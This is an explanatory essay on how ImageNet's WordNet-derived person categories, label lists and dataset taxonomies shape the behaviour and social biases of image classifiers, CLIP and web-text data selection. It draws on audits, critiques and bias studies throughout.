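Yang and colleagues acknowledge that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and they planned to let the public report more categories. Twelve students from one department are a small panel for judging words about groups as varied as orphans and Zen Buddhists. Their judgments were also not entirely consistent. The instructions gave "Woman" as an example of a sensitive category because it classifies people by sex, but the panel rated "daughter" and "sister" as safe, although both words also classify people by sex and require knowledge of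 a person's family.

These two words also show what is wrong with imageability as a test. "Daughter" got a perfect 5.0 and "sister" got 4.6, probably because many raters were thinking of their own daughters and sisters. But no visible feature separates daughters from other women and girls. Yang and colleagues recognise that a word can be easy to imagine and still hard to identify in a photograph. They used imageability as a substitute for the second property because psychologists already had a tested way to measure it. The ratings also partly reflected vocabulary: "cotter", a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. (For this purpose the error may be useful, since workers who don't know a word are likely to label pictures badly.)

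Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, examined the 158 categories that survived. They found "friend" and "stranger", which describe a relation to somebody outside the picture, and "ex-president", which depends on the date. They also found that the category "model" contained almost only sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. They write that the students assessed images for offensiveness, but the students assessed only words. "Model" is a harmless word, so a filter on words did not reject it, whatever pictures the search engines had supplied.

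They attribute these problems to an underlying mistaken belief that a photograph can reveal what a person essentially is, which they call automated essentialism. This criticism is convincing for "friend" and "mother", but less so for "gymnast" if the label only means that somebody in the picture is doing gymnastics. WordNet's entry, however, names a kind of person, who is still a gymnast when doing something else. Yang and colleagues saw the same difficulty with "basketball player" and wondered whether a label for a person interacting with a basketball would be better.

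The researchers also studied who appeared in the pictures, using 100 images from each of 139 safe and imageable categories. On average, workers marked 6.2% of a category's images as showing somebody with dark skin, but for "rapper" the figure was 66.4%. To count people this way, the researchers had to create new categories: male, female and unsure for gender, three groups for skin colour, and four for age. They decided not to publish the annotations for individual images because getting someone's gender or age wrong could distress that person.

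### What a classifier learned from the pictures

Yang and colleagues also tested whether imageable categories were easier for a model to recognise. They picked 143 safe categories, none of them a subcategory of another, with at least 1,000 images each. They trained ResNet34, a standard image classifier of the time, from scratch on 700 images per category, and used another 100 per category for validation and 200 for testing.

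The model chose the right category for 55.9% of the test images. Accuracy was 63.8% on categories with an imageability of 4 or more and 53.0% on the rest. The correlation between a category's imageability and the model's accuracy was positive but weak (r = 0.23, p = 0.0048). Squaring r gives about 0.05, so imageability accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in accuracy among categories.

The non-visual categories were harder to learn on average, though the researchers had thought they might be especially easy if search engines returned stereotyped pictures that all looked alike. Still, the 53.0% accuracy was far above the 0.7% that random guessing would give with 143 categories. A developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed that most of these labels were unsuitable for pictures.

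"Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, is the clearest example. Raters gave it an imageability of only 2.5, but the model got 89% of its test images right. The searches returned many pictures of ancient artefacts, and workers approved them, sometimes apparently without reading the definition. The model could therefore do well by recognising unusual objects and colours, even in pictures without people.

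"Bridegroom" had the opposite result, with a perfect 5.0 for imageability but an accuracy of only 40%. The main reason was that WordNet's lexicographers had given the word two entries, one for a man who has recently married and one for a man taking part in his own wedding ceremony. The distinction may be useful in a dictionary, but in the dataset it produced two categories of men at weddings, and the model lost points for choosing the wrong one.

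For "conversational partner," the workers approved pictures of people talking, which fit the definition, but the pictures had so little in common that the model reached only 20.5%. Yang and colleagues say more research is needed to separate the effects of the searches, the workers, the raters and the model.

### The case made in *Excavating AI*

Crawford and Paglen published their essay two days after the ImageNet team's post. Its most quoted passages list cruel labels, but its main argument would hold even if ImageNet had contained no slurs. They argue that datasets of this kind are built on the assumption that every noun names a real and stable category whose members share a visible essence, which a program should be able to find given enough labelled pictures. This is roughly true of apples but not of kleptomaniacs, a category ImageNet's makers built by the same procedure. It included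 a photograph of a young woman lying on a beach towel.

Crawford and Paglen compare this with physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces and bodies. ImageNet's makers probably did not believe in physiognomy, but the comparison fairly describes the task, because a developer who trains a model to predict "kleptomaniac" from photographs has to act as if kleptomaniacs look different from other people.

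The essay also criticises the hierarchy that ImageNet took from WordNet, in which "hermaphrodite" stood under "bisexual", which stood under "sensualist". Because each category is defined as a kind of the one above it, this order classes every intersex person as a bisexual and a sensualist. Workers could not have corrected the mistake, because they were only asked to match pictures to a category and had no way to question its position.

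Yang and colleagues, who included makers of ImageNet, supplied the best evidence for the main claim of Crawford and Paglen's essay. They concluded that at most 158 of the 2,832 person categories, less than 6%, should remain. They rejected 1,081 of the others although they found nothing offensive in the words. Deleting slurs would therefore have solved only a small part of the problem, as Crawford and Paglen had argued.

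Crawford and Paglen disagree with Yang and colleagues about whether the remaining labels can be acceptable. Crawford and Paglen write that no neutral vantage point exists for training data and that deleting offensive terms is no easy fix. Yang and colleagues want people to decide case by case, and they suggest that identifying swimmers for safety monitoring might be justified. The swimmer example seems right even without a neutral vantage point, because a lifeguard's system has a clear purpose and a camera can see whether someone is in the water. But that justification depends on a particular use, and ImageNet's makers had built a general collection without deciding what the person labels were for.

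### What *ImageNet Roulette* demonstrated

Crawford and Paglen left out proper nouns and categories with fewer than 100 pictures when they trained the classifier behind *ImageNet Roulette*. When someone uploaded a photograph, a separate program looked for faces and sent each one to the classifier. If it found none, it sent the whole photograph.

*How AI Selfie App ImageNet Roulette Took the Internet by Storm* (Gat, 2019) describes an artist who tried the app several times. It labeled him "swot, grind, nerd, wonk, dweeb" with his glasses on, "rape suspect" when he took them off, and "first offender" when he rearranged his hair and smiled. According to Silicon Republic, the app labeled the reporter Julia Carrie Wong, who is biracial, with two anti-Asian slurs. These results show that a model will apply such labels to real people if its training data include them. The app showed this to far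 more people than a technical paper could reach. *The world through AI's eye* (Axios, 2019) reported more than a million uses a day.

The results people shared don't show how often this happened, because people are more likely to share a shocking label than a dull one. Some users got "woman" or "person". The site's design may also have made the model perform worse. ImageNet's pictures often show clothes, tools and surroundings, and a model that had learned to recognise a trumpeter partly by the trumpet would have had little useful information when given only a face. Axios reported that some AI experts had criticised the site for giving a false impression of ImageNet, which researchers had used mainly for recognising objects.

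### The three person categories in the common subset

When researchers say "ImageNet", they usually mean a subset of 1,000 categories used in an annual competition to compare image classifiers. Only three of these categories are of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A classifier trained on this subset therefore could not label anyone a kleptomaniac. Barber (2019), in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, points out that the models people reuse in other research and products are typically trained on this subset. Crawford and Paglen knew that the subset was different, but wrongly wrote that it did not include the "Person" category at all.

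This greatly reduces the harm that can be attributed to the person labels but does not eliminate it, because developers also trained models on the full dataset and kept using old copies of it. Barber reports that about 15% of the images in the other categories also contain people. A model can therefore learn associations with people that no person label describes.

ImageNet's team had been auditing its data for a year when the artwork's website went viral. It had already disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and submitted its paper in August. These dates also count against the popular story that the artwork forced ImageNet to clean up its data, a claim that *Computer vision in tactical AI art* (2024) calls conjecture. Crawford and Paglen thank Olga Russakovsky, one of the audit's authors, in their acknowledgements. Still, the full dataset had been online for about a decade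 by 2019, and Paglen told Barber that its makers seemed to have had no idea what was in it.

### Lyons's criticism

The most detailed criticism of *Excavating AI* concerns its account of JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen used JAFFE to explain how a training set works before turning to ImageNet. They wrote that its purpose was to help machines recognise emotions in new pictures, and that it relied on several assumptions, including that there are six emotions plus a neutral state and that a face reliably reveals what a person feels.

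Michael Lyons, one of JAFFE's creators, rejects nearly all of this. He explains in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) that he and his colleagues designed the pictures in 1996 to test a mathematical model of how people perceive faces. Their original study trained no classifier. They had always described the expressions as posed, and a file that came with the pictures warned users not to take the labels as pure emotions. Lyons also objects to grouping JAFFE with ImageNet, because his team photographed volunteers who had agreed to take part under stated conditions, while ImageNet's makers collected strangers' pictures from the web.

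The JAFFE team had published evidence against the assumptions that Crawford and Paglen attributed to it. Sixty Japanese women rated how strongly each picture expressed each of six emotions. *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (Lyons, 2021) reports that "fear" got the highest rating for only 25% of the pictures in which a volunteer had posed fear. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans recognised one of the anger poses as anger. Lyons accuses Crawford and Paglen of inventing "implicit claims" that were easy to refute.

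He also accuses them of a double standard because they criticised ImageNet's makers for using people's photographs without consent, then exhibited more than a hundred JAFFE pictures in Milan without asking the women or the researchers. One of the women later appeared in a photograph for sale at Getty Images. *AI & Society* published the essay in 2021 and corrected it the same year. According to the correction (Crawford and Paglen, 2021), the editor removed the sentence about JAFFE's purpose and a figure that raised copyright and consent concerns.

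Lyons is right about why JAFFE was made, and his complaint about consent is serious, but neither point affects the evidence about ImageNet. He says he sympathises with Crawford and Paglen's overall aims, and he himself calls some of ImageNet's person labels "bizarre and demeaning". However, he doubts that better labels would make surveillance acceptable, because the people watching would still have power over the people they watch. Removing every bad category from a face-recognition dataset would not answer that objection.

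Lyons's own account of JAFFE also supports a more careful version of their argument. After he and his colleagues shared the pictures, other researchers used them to train and compare programs that classify facial expressions. They often treated the word the experimenters had used to request a pose as the correct answer for the photograph, even though the file with the warning came with the pictures. In 2007 Lyons warned publicly that scoring well on such a benchmark was not the same as recognising emotion. He suspects that most of the engineers who used JAFFE had never thought much about the psychology of emotion.

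## How training and prompting turn a label list into model behaviour

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model CLIP, points out that image datasets usually label each picture with a numeric code and keep the English category names in a separate file. One dataset of flowers and one of German traffic signs did not seem to include the names at all. Researchers could still train classifiers on them, because standard training uses only the numbers.

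A word like "snob" affects a standard classifier indirectly. It helped determine which pictures ImageNet's makers collected and grouped, and it reappears when somebody reads the output. CLIP, by contrast, uses the word itself in its calculation.

### Training on numbered categories

A standard classifier works in two stages. Most of the network turns the pixels of a picture *x* into a list of numbers *h*(*x*), which researchers call the picture's representation. The last layer then computes a score for each category *k*:

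$$z_k = a_k \cdot h(x)$$

Here *a*ₖ is another list of numbers, the weights for category *k*. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the human label is category number *y*, the usual measure of the model's error is the cross-entropy loss:

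$$L = -\log p_y$$

The loss is 0.11 if the model gives the labelled category a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gives 10%. To lower the loss for a picture, training raises the score of the labelled category in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers the score of every other category in proportion to that category's probability.

The formulas also leave out WordNet's is-a links. If a model shown a Burmese cat assigns 10% to the right category and 90% to a wrong one, the loss is 2.30 whether the wrong category is "Siamese cat" or "truck". Researchers can use the hierarchy in special loss functions or measure how bad an error is by distance in the tree, but standard training does not use it. Crawford and Paglen fairly criticise ImageNet for placing "hermaphrodite" under "sensualist", but a standard classifier would not learn that judgment unless a developer merged the pictures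 from the lower category into the higher one.

The way a dataset groups its pictures affects the model. If a dataset's makers put photographs of frightened people in category 1,403, the model learns to give that number to similar photographs, whatever name the file lists beside it. A developer can later change the name from "coward" to "frightened person" without retraining the model, but the new label will appear on the same photographs as the old one.

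Researchers also still have to decide by hand how to turn a classifier's output numbers back into words. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) tested eight classifiers on ambiguous duck-rabbit pictures. Each classifier had 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the researchers had to choose which of them counted as "duck" or "rabbit". *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) used 40 ImageNet classifiers and scored a broad label, such as an animal, by adding up the probabilities of all the ImageNet categories that belong to it.

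Scoring a broad label by adding up the probabilities of the categories it covers can favour subjects that the taxonomy divides finely. If a model spread its probability evenly over 1,000 categories, a broad label covering 100 of them would get 10%, while one covering a single category would get 0.1%. WordNet's level of detail can therefore influence an answer even when nobody looks at the detailed names.

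### How labels pull pictures together

Training changes the representations as well as the weights in the last layer. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, describes what happens when developers keep training a network that already labels every training picture correctly. The representations of all the pictures in a category shrink towards their average, and the network assigns a new picture to the category whose average is nearest. A common measure of this compares the scatter within categories, Σ_W, with the scatter of the category averages, Σ_B:

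$$NC_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

*C* is the number of categories. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which here works roughly like dividing by Σ_B, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the result. The measure approaches zero as the pictures in each category converge.

Meanwhile the category averages become equally distant from one another. For *C* categories, the cosine of the angle between any two averages, measured from their common centre, approaches −1/(*C* − 1). With 1,000 categories this is about −0.001, so every pair is almost at a right angle. In a fully collapsed network, the average for "nurse" would be no closer to "doctor" than to "truck".

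Real networks only approach this state. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions for it, including equal numbers of examples in each category and labels that treat near-identical examples alike. ImageNet's person categories broke the labelling condition, for instance by including two entries for "bridegroom". Researchers disagree about whether the collapse extends to pictures the network did not train on.

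If collapse were complete, the labels alone would determine how a network represents its training pictures. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* They merged the ten categories of the CIFAR-10 image dataset into pairs with little in common, such as airplane with dog, cat with ship and deer with truck, and trained a network on the five merged labels.

The pictures collapsed into five clusters, but within each cluster the two original categories still formed separate groups. A program that looked for two groups in every cluster could reconstruct the ten categories. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the reconstructed labels, and it got more than 93% of the test pictures right, about as many as the same kind of network gets after training on all ten labels. The groups remained after 1,000 passes through the training data. Merging two categories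 under one label therefore changes a model's answers, but it doesn't necessarily erase the difference between the categories inside the model.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu also split each of the ten categories in half at random, which produced 20 labels with no real difference between the halves of a category. Partway through training, the pictures formed ten clusters that matched the real categories. Later the network memorised the arbitrary split, and the pictures formed 20 clusters. For new pictures, the network would still have to guess which half they belonged to. This is a reason to distrust high training accuracy for a label like "snob", because a large network can fit its training pictures perfectly even if nothing visible supports the label.

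### Coarse and fine labels

A category scheme's makers also decide how finely to divide each subject, which can affect a trained model's accuracy. In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), Hong, Cui and colleagues trained a network on the full ImageNet dataset with labels from different levels of the WordNet hierarchy, then trained it further on the common subset of 1,000 categories. The more categories they used in the initial training, the more accurate the final classifier was. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) reports that the most specific labels, at the ends of WordNet's branches, worked best. Experiments with a dataset of plants and animals suggested that extra labels help only if the hierarchy is meaningful.

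Hong and colleagues explain the benefit of finer labels with cats and dogs. If these are the only two labels, a network can classify nearly every training picture by the shape of the ears. Training then does little to teach it what fur looks like, so it may fail on a close-up of a cat's fur. With a separate label for each breed, details that are rare in the whole dataset become common within a category, and the network learns them too. They proved a version of this for a simplified two-layer network. After training on coarse labels, its error became negligible on easy pictures but stayed large on hard ones that lacked the common features. Training on fine labels made the error negligible on both.

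This probably differs from the finding that a network can recover ten categories from five labels because that experiment paired unrelated categories. To group dogs with airplanes and cats with ships, a network has to tell dogs from cats, so it must learn what each animal looks like. A network that only has to separate dogs from cats can ignore the breeds.

In these experiments the researchers changed the labels and kept the pictures, so they can attribute the difference in accuracy to the label taxonomy. They did not test categories of people separately or measure the effect on clothing. If the result carries over, a scheme with many labels for European clothing and one for everything worn in West Africa would produce a model that is worse at recognising West African clothing, even if every label were polite.

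### When the name goes into the calculation

CLIP has no fixed list of categories. Its developers trained it on pictures and the text that accompanied them on the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a text into a list of the same length. Training makes each picture's list more similar to the list for its own text and less similar to the lists for the other texts in the batch.

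To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer types in the category names, usually inside a phrase such as "A photo of a nurse." The score for category *k* is

$$z_k = \frac{\cos\left(f(x),\, g(t_k)\right)}{\tau}$$

where *f*(*x*) is the encoded picture, *g*(*t*ₖ) is the encoded phrase, and τ is a number, fixed after training, that stretches the differences between scores. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities as before. The encoded phrase does the job of the weights *a*ₖ in a standard classifier, so changing a word changes the score.

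ImageNet has one category for cranes that fly and another for cranes on building sites. The shared name doesn't affect a standard classifier, because the two categories have different numbers and different pictures. CLIP is given the same word for both, so it has no way to distinguish the two senses. "Boxer" causes a similar problem in a dataset of pets, where it means a breed of dog. Wording affects accuracy even when names are clear. On ImageNet, "A photo of a ..." raised CLIP's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name, and averaging 80 different phrases added another 3.5.

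A value judgment in a label's name can affect which pictures CLIP matches to it. If a developer replaces "frightened person" with "coward", CLIP may match the label to different faces, depending on the pictures that appeared with each term during training. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) gives the example that if pictures of men often come with text about criminals, CLIP will to some extent learn to associate men with crime. *Vision Language Models Performing Zero Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups* (2023) reports that gender biases in CLIP resemble those in word2vec, an older program that learned from text alone. This suggests that some of the associations come from how people write, as well as from the pictures.

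In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 374 words on four versions of CLIP. For each word, they retrieved the best-matching pictures from FairFace, a dataset of faces labelled by age, gender and seven racial groups. The search for "terrorist" returned mostly Middle Eastern men. One version associated "homemaker" with women, most strongly Indian women. The researchers found the same stereotypes in a large collection of pictures and text that developers had used to train CLIP models.

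Retrieval ranks many pictures against a single word, so competition with other labels on a list can't explain these results. They have a different weakness, which ImageNet's makers also encountered, because a search returns faces even for a word for something no face can show. The study is good evidence about which faces CLIP ranks highest for "terrorist", but it does not show that CLIP would assign that label if better ones were available.

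CLIP's developers also used WordNet, though in a smaller role. To collect pictures and text, they made a list of search queries and added every WordNet synset not already on it. CLIP then learned from the text that accompanied the pictures, so WordNet influenced what the developers searched for but did not supply the labels.

### A worked example of forced choice

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so a model has to divide everything among the categories on its list. Suppose the list has only "thief" and "nurse", and a photograph scores 2 for "thief" and 1 for "nurse". Since *e*² is 7.39 and *e*¹ is 2.72, "thief" gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. A developer now adds "child", which scores 3 for the same photograph:

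| Category | Score | Two categories | Three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| thief | 2 | 73% | 24% |
| nurse | 1 | 27% | 9% |
| child | 3 | not on the list | 67% |

The model has not changed, and it still gives "thief" a score of 2. The photograph always matched "child" better, but the old list did not include that label.

The 73% is also less informative than it looks. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −5 and −6 would give the same percentages as 2 and 1. A high probability for "thief" means that it fits better than "nurse", but both may fit badly. CLIP can multiply similarities by up to 100, and at that maximum a gap of only 0.01 between two cosine similarities produces a split of 73% to 27%.

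Adding a category changes the top answer only if the new category scores highest. If "child" had scored 0, "thief" would have dropped to 67% but stayed in first place. Adding "child" therefore does little to correct the result for a photograph of an adult whom the model wrongly matches with "thief".

Some systems avoid this competition by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. A common formula is 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*), which gives "thief" 88% and "nurse" 73% in this example, whatever else is on the list. The developer then has to choose a threshold above which a label appears. Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* that a good threshold depends on the application, and that CLIP's scores have no meaningful scale to base one on.

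### Adding "child" to CLIP's list

OpenAI researchers ran an experiment much like this example on real faces. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) discusses it as part of a study of CLIP's possible harms, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* gives detailed figures. The researchers had CLIP classify 10,000 FairFace pictures using 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined one of seven racial groups with male or female. The researchers added three labels about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan").

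CLIP gave a crime label to 16.5% of the pictures of men and 9.8% of the pictures of women. It gave a non-human label to 4.9% of all pictures, but the rate was about 14% for pictures of Black people and less than 8% for every other racial group. About 14% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under also got a non-human label, and about 18% got a crime label, compared with a crime-label rate of about 12% for people between 20 and 60.

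The researchers then added the single label "child" and ran the same pictures again. The table shows the percentage of pictures in each age group that got either a crime label or a non-human label:

| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
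| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The rate fell by almost nine tenths for children aged 3 to 9 and by half for people aged 10 to 19, but barely moved for adults. Both tests used the same model and pictures, so the drop can be attributed to the change in the label list. The original list probably did badly on children because its 14 demographic labels were for men and women. None of them fit a six-year-old, whereas "suspicious person" did not specify an adult. The researchers had treated adults as the default, much as library headings assume that accountants are men.

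The list explains less about the differences between racial groups. CLIP chose from the same labels for everyone, so the higher rate of non-human labels for Black people must come from what CLIP had learned or from differences between the photographs. Leaving "gorilla" off the list would have prevented CLIP from applying that insult to anyone in this test, but it would not have changed the association inside the model.

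A test on surveillance images shows that a longer list can also make a model less accurate. The CLIP researchers asked the model to pick the right description of a scene from at least six captions, and it succeeded 91.8% of the time. When they added a nearly correct caption, such as "parking lot with red car" for a picture of a white car, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the added caption 40.7% of the time. The change to the list can explain this drop too, but here the shorter list had hidden a weakness in the model.

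The probability threshold a developer sets for showing labels can also make the same model and label list look fairly harmless or plainly sexist. In a test on photographs of members of the US Congress, the most probable labels at a threshold of 4% included "lawmaker" and "legislator" for both sexes. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" also appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

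Changing a picture while keeping the label list fixed can have a similar effect. *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) describes a test in which CLIP had four labels to choose from for a photograph of a man and a woman: man, woman, missing person and suspected murderer. Drawing a circle around one of the people made CLIP more likely to choose "missing person" or "suspected murderer". The list stayed the same, so it can't explain the shift. The researchers suspect that the training data included police footage and missing-person reports with circled faces. They used only one photograph in this demonstration, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

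### Training on ImageNet's pictures without its labels

One way to isolate the effect of labels is to train a model without them. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) examines two such models, iGPT and SimCLRv2, both trained on the pictures in ImageNet's commonly used subset. iGPT learned to predict the next pixel, and SimCLRv2 learned to match altered versions of the same picture.

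The researchers adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people associate two ideas. For a model, they measured how similar its representations of two sets of pictures were. For example, they took pictures of men and women and pictures of careers and family life. For each career or family picture *w*, they computed

$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

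where *A* is the set of pictures of men and *B* the set of pictures of women. A positive value means that *w* is closer to the men. The effect size *d* is the average for the career pictures minus the average for the family pictures, divided by the standard deviation over all of them. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

Both models associated men with careers and women with family (*d* = 0.62 for iGPT and 0.74 for SimCLRv2). Both also associated Black people with weapons and white people with tools (*d* = 0.86 and 1.38). Of the 15 human biases the researchers tried to reproduce, 8 appeared in at least one model. Their significance threshold of *p* < 0.10 was lenient, especially with two models and many tests, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce 8.

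Other results were mixed. The direct test of whether the models associated white people with pleasant pictures and Black people with unpleasant ones found no significant bias. In both models, the measured effect was medium-sized and in the opposite direction (−0.62 and −0.57), but the test used only six pictures of each racial group. Several other tests also used fewer than ten, so these small tests could easily have missed a real bias.

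Neither model used labels in training, so the associations can't have come from learning WordNet's categories. Steed and Caliskan attribute them to how pictures on the web portray people. But the experiment doesn't completely remove WordNet's influence, because ImageNet's makers used WordNet's nouns to decide which pictures to collect. Ruling it out would require a similar model trained on pictures collected without a list of categories.

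Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases*, made a more direct comparison by applying 39 of these tests to 13 networks with the same architecture. Eleven had trained on ImageNet's pictures without labels, one had trained with labels, and one was untrained, with random weights. At a stricter 1% threshold, a network trained to tell which way up a picture was showed no biases, while networks trained to match altered versions of a picture showed between 8 and 12. Several of these showed more biases than the network trained with labels, so a network can test as biased without having trained on labels.

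The untrained network also showed many biases in the test, although it could not have learned any. Sirotkin and colleagues suspected that the test pictures were responsible. When they scrambled the pixels in one set of pictures, leaving only the colours and brightness intact, 11 of the 13 biases they rechecked still appeared. The pleasant pictures tended to be brighter than the unpleasant ones, so a network could associate light skin with pleasantness just by responding to brightness.

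This weakens some of Steed and Caliskan's evidence, particularly iGPT's strong preference for lighter skin. It does not show that all their results were false, since the trained networks differed widely on the same pictures. Labels may also have some effect, because biases in the network trained with them became much stronger in the last layers. Sirotkin and colleagues think this may be because those layers are closest to the labels. But the common subset has only three categories of people, so neither study can show what training on the full list of person labels would do.

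### Value judgments in ordinary categories

Categories that seem to have nothing to do with people can also require value judgments, because a classifier has to apply some boundary even where people may reasonably disagree about it. In *What Values Do ImageNet-trained Classifiers Enact?*, Penman, Babu and Raghunathan (2024) found 118 ImageNet categories whose boundaries raise open social questions, such as what counts as nutritious or what it means to be modest. Their tests identified at least seven values in the classifiers' decisions. They stress that these values, unlike social bias, need not be morally bad.

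Penman and colleagues also found that a classifier's performance did not simply follow the proportions of different subgroups in its training pictures. Finding where a model draws a category's boundary therefore requires testing the model. Their method can identify a value in a classifier's behaviour, but it can't show how much of that value came from the category list, because all the classifiers had learned from ImageNet, where WordNet's nouns, the search results and the workers' votes all helped to set the boundaries.

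### Commercial taggers and faces with Down syndrome

The cause is even harder to find in commercial services, because outsiders can't inspect the training data. In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025) tested two of these services, Clarifai and Amazon Rekognition, on 400 photographs. Half showed people with Down syndrome and half people without it, with equal numbers of men and women.

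Both services recognised 85% of the males with Down syndrome as male, while Clarifai recognised 97% of the males without it and Amazon 94%. Both estimated age correctly about half the time for each group, but their mistakes differed between the groups. Clarifai put 17 of the 51 people in their twenties with Down syndrome into an age range below 20, compared with 2 of the 25 without it. Amazon did the same with 15 of the 51 and 3 of the 25. Both services also labelled people with Down syndrome "child" more often, although the two groups contained similar numbers of children.

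Each service used the same labels for everyone, so the list alone can't explain why its results differed between the groups. Rondina and colleagues think the services were probably trained on too few pictures of people with Down syndrome, which is plausible, but they had no access to the training data. The photographs being compared may also have contributed, because those of people with Down syndrome came from web searches and stock-photo sites, while the comparison group came from a dataset of famous people, some of whom may look younger than they are because of make-up or surgery.

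The labels differed more between men and women than between people with and without Down syndrome. Clarifai gave labels about looks to women 316 times and to men 135 times, but gave labels about education more often to men. It used "sexy" only for people it had classified as female. Amazon's labels were mostly names of things in the picture, such as "jeans" or "hat", whereas many of Clarifai's were adjectives describing the person.

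The list can explain why "sexy" was available as a label. Someone at Clarifai had decided that a program should be able to apply it to a stranger's photograph, including that of a person with Down syndrome. The list can't explain why only women got the label, since Clarifai could have applied it to men too. The comparison with Amazon doesn't settle that question either, because the two services differ in their models and presumably in their training data, as well as in their labels.

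## Library and government subject schemes in text data for AI

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, so its training documents need no labels. Developers use labels earlier, when they choose which documents to train on and how much of each kind to include. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Organize the Web* that crawlers gather web pages without a hierarchy of concepts, whereas ImageNet's makers used one. Several groups have therefore sorted the pages after collection, some using categories taken from libraries.

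These labels affect a language model less directly than the label "snob" affected an image classifier. The label "religion" itself is usually left out of training, so a value judgment in the scheme can affect the model only by changing which text is selected, such as how many pages that somebody filed under religion are included.

### Dewey-like numbers for 23.6 billion web pages

*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Essential AI built a public dataset of 23.6 billion English web documents, each labeled in twelve categories. Three of the categories are levels of the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain set of subject numbers. John Mark Ockerbloom released it in 2010 and meant it to be compatible with the Dewey Decimal Classification. As in Dewey's system, each added digit narrows the subject, so 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is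 algebra. The other nine categories cover the type of page, the kind of thinking it shows, its quality, and any damage from converting it to plain text.

The team started with 248.4 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Removing duplicates left 70.5 billion, and dropping pages in other languages left 34.8 billion. The team also removed pages that were very short or repetitive, and pages with more than ten words from a list of obscene terms. Pages that scored high enough as mathematics or code were exempt from the obscenity check. The collection thus reflected decisions about language and decency before the team applied the subject scheme.

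Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), labelled 104.6 million documents by following long written instructions. The team then trained a model with half a billion parameters to reproduce those labels and ran it on the whole collection, which took 512 chips about a week. The smaller model was fifty times as fast, and its labels agreed with those of two stronger models nearly as often as the larger model's did.

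The small model is fast partly because it isn't given the instructions. It receives only a document and a very short prompt, and returns a string of codes. What the instructions said about a category affects its labels only through the examples it was trained on. A library cataloguer who thinks a class is badly defined can look up the rule and argue with it. To change a definition in Essential-Web, the developers would have to rewrite the instructions, label a new sample with the large model, retrain the small one and run it over the collection again. Some categories had little definition to begin with. Two of them come from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme teachers use to describe learning goals. For these, the team relied on what the large model had already learned about the scheme.

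Every document must have a primary label in each category and may have a second one. The model can answer "unclassified" for page type and "indeterminate" for quality. The ten main subject classes include no such option, so a page with no clear subject still gets a subject number, though some of these pages may end up in the class for general works.

### What a subject query leaves out

Developers select pages by querying their labels. For example, a query for number 51 returns the pages labelled as mathematics. Hojel and colleagues say that writing a query for a chemistry collection takes less than 15 minutes, whereas developers previously had to train a new classifier for each subject.

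The query used to select medical text shows how a page's subject labels can determine whether a model is trained on it. To qualify, a page needed medicine as one of its two subject labels and either medicine or one of a few sciences, such as chemistry, as the other. A page on the history of hospitals labeled medicine and history would not qualify, nor would a page on medical ethics labeled medicine and philosophy. The query also excluded news, personal blogs and comment sections, where patients are most likely to write about their own illnesses. These choices are sensible for a dataset meant to improve answers to medical exam questions, but they would be worse for a model meant to talk to patients, and a developer who reuses the dataset may not notice them.

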